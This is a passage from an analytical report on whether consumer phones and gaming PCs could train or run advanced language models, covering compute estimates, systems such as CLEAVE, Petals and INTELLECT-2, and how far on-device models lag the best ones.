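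For a 10^26 FLOP run, an efficiency of 63% raises the minimum from 2.9 million gaming GPUs to 4.6 million. Keeping many copies of the model adds to this number because it increases the computation needed. If the increase follows Epoch AI's extrapolation, the network ends up with about 7,000 copies and needs nearly six times as many FLOP, which would take 26 million GPUs. The run would therefore need about 2% to 10% of the gaming GPUs in use. These percentages assume that each GPU is available for eight hours a day. They double if GPUs are available only for the four hours a day that gaming PCs are now on and unused.

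The low end assumes no penalty, which has some support. Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in one place, although the run can't have had more than a few dozen copies of the model.

Many gaming PCs would also fail the entry requirements. Avraham and colleagues required a 200-megabit connection because averaging failed more often in simulations at 50 and 100 megabits. A typical home upload speed is 60 megabits. By their analysis, larger models need less bandwidth per unit of computing, so the requirement might fall as training runs grow.

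Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. The same number of today's average gaming GPUs, running eight hours a day at 63% efficiency, would do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is a little over half the EU threshold, before any penalty for multiple copies.

### CLEAVE and the case of phones

Splitting a model by layers still requires too much memory on each phone. Xue and colleagues calculate that training Llama2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, takes 1.5 terabytes of memory with a batch of 128 passages. If both the batch and the layers are divided among about 4,000 devices, each device still needs 3 gigabytes, six times the limit they use for a phone app. Their system, CLEAVE, therefore divides the individual matrix multiplications inside each layer.

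Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication depends on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. A central server sends a phone some rows and some columns, and the phone returns the block of results they determine. The block is usually much smaller than the inputs, which suits home connections, where downloads are 2 to 10 times as fast as uploads. The server keeps the parameters and does everything except the large multiplications, which make up more than 99% of the computation.

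This design uses no lossy compression or delayed averaging, so its results match those of ordinary training except for rounding. If a phone drops out, the server only has to reassign that phone's unfinished blocks. In the simulations, recovery was at least 100 times faster than with earlier systems, which have to recompute a whole layer or reload a saved state.

CLEAVE's results so far all come from simulations. Xue and colleagues modeled the speeds of devices and connections, and assumed that devices fail independently, although phones mostly drop out in the morning and whole neighborhoods can lose power. Their largest tests had 8,192 candidate devices. They estimate that one server with a 200-gigabit connection can handle 1,000 to 2,000 devices at a time, and propose adding servers for larger groups. A run with 58 million phones would have about 19 million working at once, so it would need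 roughly 10,000 of these servers.

The reported training times also disagree. For Llama2-13B, one table gives 16.6 seconds per batch on 512 devices, half the time of a single A100, an older data-center chip. Another gives 1,037 seconds for the same model and batch size on 1,024 devices. The difference has enormous consequences for a 10^26 FLOP run at eight hours a day:

| Reported time per batch | Useful speed per device (billion FLOP/s) | Devices needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
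|---|---|---|
| 16.6 seconds on 512 devices | 1,200 | 29 million |
| 1,037 seconds on 1,024 devices | 10 | 3.6 billion |

The shorter time is almost certainly wrong. The worked example behind it gives each device ten rows and ten columns of a matrix multiplication with 671 million results. Each device would produce 100 results, so 512 devices would produce 51,200, less than 0.01% of the total. If the devices split the whole multiplication at the same connection speeds, the forward pass alone would take about 150 seconds. The forward pass is a third of the work, so a batch would take several minutes, much closer to the longer figure.

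At 1,037 seconds, the 1,024 devices together do about 10 trillion useful FLOP/s, a thirtieth of what one H100 does at 30% utilization. Phones would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so faster phone chips would hardly help.

### The decentralized runs so far

The table lists the main decentralized runs, with FLOP calculated as six times parameters times tokens.

| Run | Published | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | Hardware |
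|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants' machines |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

None of these runs comes within a factor of 20 of the EU threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest, ran entirely on data-center chips. Pluralis-8B used about a twentieth as many FLOP as Covenant-72B, and its pool had the same rated 16-bit speed as about 41 H100s.

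Training over the internet can produce a decent model for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, Lidin and colleagues report 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model that was almost three years old.

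The communication software has improved too. The chips training Covenant-72B spent about 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B is seven times as large.

Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which appears to be about ten times too high. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days. With Lidin and colleagues' settings, each participant processed 11.8 million tokens per round, and a round lasted about 21 minutes. For 20 participants, that comes to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the run would have taken about 80 days at the average turnout of 17. By this estimate, the largest data centers of 2025 were nearly 4,000 times as fast as Templar, rather than 300 times.

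Gaming cards also train models well when they don't have to work over the internet. In *Puro-2B*, Chen (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models on Nvidia's RTX 5090, using up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The best one cost less than $6,900 in computing and performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The savings came from cheap hardware, 8-bit arithmetic, and carefully chosen data and training methods. If that model used all 1.4 trillion tokens, 10^26 FLOP at the same price per operation would cost about $40 million, though a model too large for a few cards wouldn't train as cheaply.

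### Whether decentralized networks can catch up

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but that the networks are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. It is optimistic about the technology because each run so far has used only a few of the available methods. INTELLECT-1, for example, relied only on infrequent averaging and 8-bit rounding. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone would allow a model eight times as large and a run with 64 times as many FLOP.

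The computing power used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last, because its comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that decentralized networks can grow only 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, the total FLOP per run would grow 50- to 5,000-fold.

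Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. The trend would then end well before the networks caught up, which strengthens the conclusion. The training runs of 2026 are also below the trend. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now, 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

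Long had answered several of these doubts in advance. He agrees that volunteers will never supply enough computing power, citing how briefly Folding@home's peak lasted. He argues that payment changes this, because Bitcoin's miners drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Agora is partly a plan for paying contributors. No participant holds the whole model, so nobody can simply copy it, and the contributors could charge for its use and share the income.

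The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker now than when it was made. Bitcoin used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, which is still far more than any single AI site uses, but all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would need about 55 gigawatts, three times as much. Also, most of Bitcoin's machines weren't in people's homes.

Long also argues that the price of training matters less than the quality of the model, because customers will choose the best one. On this view, decentralized networks could win despite higher costs by assembling several orders of magnitude more computing power than any company. The total capacity of consumer devices is too small for that. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its chips sustain 60% of their peak, a network would need almost 40% of the current idle capacity of all the world's consumer devices to match them, before any losses from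 distributing the work.

Long notes that home devices need no cooling plant and can use cheap local electricity. Xue and colleagues measured lower energy use on small devices. Fifteen phones would need 98 watt-hours for a job that takes a workstation graphics card 152 watt-hours, and four laptops would need only 27. But the card ran at less than a tenth of its peak in a similar test. If phones performed no better than they did in that test, they would use about 11 times as much electricity per FLOP as xAI's Colossus data center at 30% utilization.

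The networks also face the problem that large companies can copy their methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralized training, which has many independent contributors, from distributed training, in which one company links several of its own data centers. The same methods for reducing communication help both, so any advance that helps a network of gamers is also available to Google. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead for this reason. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained its later INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

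Shen and colleagues base their case for phones on data as well as speed. They expect public text to run short within a few years and estimate that smartphones produced 33 exabytes (33 billion gigabytes) of data in five years, assuming about 1 gigabyte per device. Owners might let a model learn from this data if the data never left their phones. Federated learning aims to make this possible by having devices train locally and share only their changes to the model, through a server or directly with one another. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, presents federated learning as a way to open up the training of large models. Kryś and colleagues also think private data could give decentralized training an advantage over data centers.

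The memory limit counters this argument, at least for now, though Epoch AI's objection about computing power does not. In ordinary federated learning, each phone has to hold the whole model. Shen and colleagues give the example of a phone that can train 100 million parameters contributing to a model with 100 billion. They say that combining many such small models into one large model is an open problem. Their claim that 60,000 phones could match DeepSeek-V3's training hardware assumes that someone has solved it.

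## What share could run advanced models

Nearly every recent phone and PC can run some language model, but very few have enough memory for one close to the best. A flagship phone runs models that score about as well as the best ones of 18 to 23 months earlier. In 2025, models on a top gaming graphics card trailed the best by 6 to 12 months. Only a desktop with hundreds of gigabytes of memory can hold the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

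If 1% of the world's consumer devices ran a small model during the hours they now sit idle, they would generate an average of about 200 million tokens per second, roughly a third of what all AI providers were generating in spring 2026. If 1% of gaming PCs shared a trillion-parameter model, they would generate about 3 million tokens per second, and each user would wait 15 seconds per token.

### How fast one device can generate text

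Devices that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. Requests to a finished model are independent, so a million phones can answer a million people without communicating with each other. (Musk's proposal for parked Teslas was for this kind of work.) The main limit is then each device's own memory, which has to hold the whole model and, as noted earlier, supply its parameters again for every token. Only the active parameters count, meaning the ones that token uses. For a single user, this gives an upper bound:

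**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters**

Long conversations run slower than this, because the device also has to read stored data about the earlier text. Speculative decoding can exceed the bound by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass over its parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this triples generation speed in data centers when memory is the bottleneck.

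Quantization means storing parameters in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter and raises the bound on speed fourfold. Careful methods lose little accuracy. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, roughly halved the memory needed, with a negligible effect on quality, by keeping about 0.1% of values at 16 bits and the rest at 8.

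Mixture-of-experts models reduce the amount of data a device must read from memory for each token, but not the amount of memory it needs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes, but the device reads only 16 of them per token. With a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, the device would read all 500.

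The table applies the bound to several devices, with all models at 4 bits.

| Device | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Model | Size (GB) | Read per token (GB) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phone (assumed) | 6 | 25 | 3 billion, dense | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 12 | 77 | 9 billion, dense | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 12 | 77 | 8 billion, about 1 billion active | 4 | 0.5 | 154 |
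| Gaming PC with RTX 3060 | 12 | 360 | 14 billion, dense | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| Gaming PC with RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 31 billion, dense | 15.5 | 15.5 | 116 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 | 819 | Kimi K2.6 | 500 | 16 | 51 |

Large-memory desktops benefit most from mixture-of-experts models. A dense model with 128 billion parameters would be an eighth the size of Kimi K2.6 but would run at only 13 tokens per second on the Mac Studio. Kimi K2.6 barely fits in memory, leaving too little for the operating system and the conversation. At 3 bits per parameter, it would take up 375 gigabytes and fit comfortably, with some further loss of quality.

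Measured speeds are below the bound, sometimes far below. The 7-billion-parameter model that Cai and colleagues ran on a phone reached about 80% of the bound. For Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters judging by its name, the bound on an iPhone 17 Pro is about 50 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports 14. The model used up to 4.0 gigabytes of memory, so it may read much more per token than the 1.5 gigabytes the bound assumes.

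### Which models fit, and how far behind they are

Consumer devices can run only open-weight models. The best models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are closed, so the public can't run them at home, whatever their size.

**Phones.** Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* counts a model as small enough for phones if it fits in 8 gigabytes after quantization, including the memory for about 8,000 tokens of context. If the average phone has 6 gigabytes, it falls short of that limit. Of the 41 model versions in the August 2026 tests, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The scores below are averages over five tests of tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, science and mathematics.

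| Model | Score | Score with one minute per answer | Seconds for a short reply | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 | Over 25 | 6.9 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (mixture of experts) | 58 | 47 | 5.7 | At least 4 |

(A short reply here means reading 1,024 tokens and writing 256.)

The one-minute column is closer to what people would experience. Several of these models do well because they write long chains of reasoning, but at 14 tokens per second, Nanbeige4.2-3B produces only about 850 tokens in a minute. The mixture-of-experts model leads under that limit. It has nearly as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B but less than a quarter of the waiting time.

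Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, help show how far these models lag behind the best ones. Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% without its reasoning mode, and Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67%. Epoch AI lists 79% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 18 months before the phone tests. The best models passed 67% between September and December 2024, 20 to 23 months before the tests. Using a coding test, the investor Tunguz also calculates that Google's Gemma 4 E4B took 23 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4o.

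These comparisons make phones look more capable than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and a small model can't store many facts. The highest score for factual accuracy among the phone models was 15%.

**Gaming cards.** Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Newer evidence suggests the gap may have grown. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog that tracks open-weight releases, reports that the biggest advances of spring 2026, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, all needed server hardware. Models for cards with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory, mainly Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, improved only gradually. The two largest versions of Gemma 4 are a 31-billion-parameter model and a 26-billion-parameter mixture of experts. At 4 bits per parameter,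 they take up about 15.5 and 13 gigabytes. The larger one needs a 24-gigabyte card because the conversation also takes up memory.

A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer predicted that by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk, an RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. If GLM 5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models, the prediction implies a gap of almost two years between those models and what the card can run, although the speaker called the prediction conservative.

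**Large-memory desktops.** A desktop that can hold the largest open-weight models lags the best closed models only by as much as those open models do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger in practice, since *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. In May 2026 Epoch AI also rated Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model, close to the level that GPT-5 had reached nine months earlier.

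### Splitting a model across the internet

People without such a desktop can divide a large model among several machines. Petals, the system that Borzunov and colleagues built, splits the model by layers, as pipeline parallelism does in training. Volunteers' machines run their layers in turn for each new token, and the user's computer picks the token from the result.

For a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, each machine in the chain sends the next one only about 24 kilobytes per token. A 100-megabit connection carries that in 2 milliseconds, but the message may take 50 milliseconds to arrive because of the distance and the equipment along the way. A faster connection doesn't shorten that delay, and the machines can't start on a token until the previous one has gone through the whole chain. In training, by contrast, all the tokens of a passage go through together.

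Borzunov and colleagues measured how bandwidth and delay affect the speed of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, when it is split among 12 simulated servers. Cutting the connection from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second left the speed at 1.24 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds reduced it to 0.57 tokens per second. Each token then took 0.95 seconds longer, or about 80 milliseconds longer per server.

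In a real test with 14 servers in Europe and North America, including two with RTX 3060s, Petals generated 0.83 tokens per second. That is much slower than people read, but faster than a single card running a model too large for its own memory, which must load the model's layers from the PC's ordinary memory for every token. Loading BLOOM at 8 bits means moving 176 gigabytes at about 31.5 gigabytes per second, which takes at least 5.6 seconds per token. When the 14 servers processed large batches of existing text instead of generating new text, they handled 179 tokens per second, because many tokens shared each delay.

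Volunteers' machines also drop out. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, so a replacement can rebuild the lost state. In a test on a smaller version of BLOOM, with 1% of transmissions made to fail, Petals generated 1,024 tokens at 2.2 per second, compared with 10.7 without failures. A simpler method that started over after each failure had not finished after an hour.

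Newer systems may reduce the delays. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model divided between a user's own device and one cloud server, so data crosses only one connection. Speculative decoding also helps because each round trip can produce several tokens. If it tripled the speed over the internet, as it does in data centers, the 14-server network would generate about 2.5 tokens per second. Running a model across a chain of strangers' machines also creates a privacy problem, since their owners might be able to reconstruct what the user wrote.

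### Why data centers get more from each reading

A data center reads the parameters once and uses them for many people's requests. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which together read 576 terabytes per second. The rack can read the whole model in 0.87 milliseconds, and every conversation gets its next token from that reading. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, adding conversations adds little time until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that point comes at about 130.

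After adjusting the calculation to match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimates that one rack generates 400,000 tokens per second while giving each user at least 35. Matching that would take about 7,800 Mac Studios, even if each reached its upper limit of 51 tokens per second. The gap in output is much larger than the gap in memory speed, since the rack's memory is only about 700 times as fast as one Mac Studio's.

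Consumer devices could also combine requests, but memory limits how many. A 12-gigabyte card holding a 14-billion-parameter model has perhaps 4 gigabytes left, enough for a few long conversations or a few dozen short ones. Combining requests also reduces the advantage of a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens use different experts. With more than about 100 users at once, the hardware has to read nearly all of the model at each step.

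### What 1% of devices could run

One percent of the devices counted earlier is about 90 million, including 65 million phones and 2.5 million gaming PCs. The estimates below use the average bandwidths from the earlier comparison, such as 25 gigabytes per second for a phone and 300 for a gaming card. They assume that each device reaches half its memory-bandwidth bound, which is between the 80% that Cai and colleagues' phone reached and the 30% of peak bandwidth that Epoch AI finds in data centers.

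| Model at 4 bits | Devices (1% of those in use) | Copies | Tokens per second with all running | Daily average with current idle hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, dense | Phones, tablets, PCs and consoles | 90 million | 1.3 billion | 200 million |
| 14 billion, dense | Gaming PCs | 2.5 million | 54 million | 9 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | Gaming PCs in groups of 100 | 25,000 | 3 million | 0.5 million |

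The first two rows assume that each device handles one request at a time, so combining requests would raise their figures, especially for gaming PCs. But many older phones have too little free memory for even the small model, and phones also need time to read prompts. Epoch AI treats 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens as typical of general use. An ordinary phone with a 2 TOPS neural processor, sustaining a quarter of that speed, would need about a minute and a half to read the input and another two minutes to write the output.

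The third row assumes each gaming card can spare 10 gigabytes. Fifty cards would have barely enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, with none left for conversations. A hundred cards would leave about 500 gigabytes free, enough for 1,800 conversations of around 8,500 tokens each. In the Petals test with 100-millisecond delays, each server added about 0.15 seconds per token, including its own computing time. At that pace, a token takes 15 seconds to pass through 100 machines. If each of the 1,800 conversations receives a token every 15 seconds, a group of 100 cards generates about 120 tokens per second. 25,000 such groups generate 3 million tokens per second.

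Eight data-center racks, with fewer than 600 chips in total, could do the same work as those 2.5 million gaming PCs, and at a usable speed. The PCs would take about four hours to write 1,000 tokens. Phones would be worse because, with 2 gigabytes to spare on each, a copy of the model would need 250 of them just to store its parameters, and every token would have to pass through all 250.

Most published data-center volumes count the tokens that models read as well as those they write. Google recently said it handled 1.2 billion tokens per second, according to Epoch AI, which also cites an estimate of about 5 billion for all providers. If models read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, Google would be generating about 130 million tokens per second and all providers about 560 million. The daily average in the table's first row is 1.5 times Google's output and about 35% of the total. On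 that basis, 2.8% of consumer devices could match the output of all providers combined.

But the tokens aren't equivalent, because a 3-billion-parameter model can't do much of what people use data centers for. The total is also out of date. Token volumes had been growing about tenfold a year, and if that continued after May, 1% of consumer devices would now supply less than a tenth of what providers generate.

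For large models, consumer devices hardly register. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, could generate 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts. Even if all 250 million gaming PCs took part and ran around the clock, they would generate about 300 million, or 1.5% of that. (The chips' output falls to 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, but the gaming PCs' output would fall as well, because longer conversations take up more of their memory.)

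### Reinforcement learning on scattered devices

Generating text is also a large part of how developers now train models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and different machines can do it without exchanging data.

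Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect did this with a 32-billion-parameter model. The process was a loop:

1. A trusted cluster sent the current parameters to the contributors' machines through relay servers.
2. Each machine generated answers to problems that a formula assigned to it, so that its owner couldn't choose the easy ones.
3. Other trusted machines checked a sample of the answers for cheating.
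4. The cluster used the accepted answers to update the model. Each round had 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems.

Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run as of December 2025, with over 800 nodes. The contributors' machines did about four times as much computing as the training cluster.

This arrangement avoids most of the obstacles to decentralized pretraining. Contributors upload only text and small proofs of their work, and if a machine drops out, the run loses a few answers. The machines also need far less memory. Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, but running it at 16 bits per parameter takes about 64 gigabytes.

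Downloads are still large, because every update changes the parameters. Sending out each new version took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Meanwhile, the machines kept working with a version at least two steps old. In trials on a much smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that answers from versions up to four steps old worked just as well. On a 100-megabit home connection, the 62-gigabyte download would take 83 minutes, or three to four steps at the pace of this run. A home PC could therefore just about keep up, unless it had to generate a very long answer, because the maximum 32,000 tokens would take 27 minutes at 20 tokens per second.

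To make cheating detectable, each machine records compact fingerprints of the model's internal state as it works. A checker then runs the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. Recording them slows a machine by only about 1%. Volunteer science projects often have to do each job twice to get similar assurance.

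INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence for consumer devices than its 800 nodes suggest. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer-grade GPUs can handle the generation, but at 16 bits the model is about twice the size of an RTX 5090's memory. A 4-bit version would fit on one card, but the checking system is designed to detect and reject quantized versions. The paper mentions contributors with full servers of H100s. It thanks only 18 contributors by name, two of whom appear to be among its authors, so a few people probably supplied many of the nodes.

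The run was also small. If the answers averaged 6,000 tokens, the middle of the main run's target range, it produced roughly 14,000 tokens of accepted answers per second. One Blackwell rack generates almost 30 times as many from a much larger model. The trained model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose only modestly, from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

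The INTELLECT-2 paper predicts that the share of computing spent on generating attempts at problems will keep rising. As problems get harder, a model fails more often, and it learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts fail. The project discarded these groups of attempts, along with those in which every attempt succeeded, and had contributors generate more. Each update therefore needs more attempts, which scattered machines can generate. But models are also getting larger, and a gaming PC can contribute only if it can hold the model being trained or split it with other machines, which adds delays.
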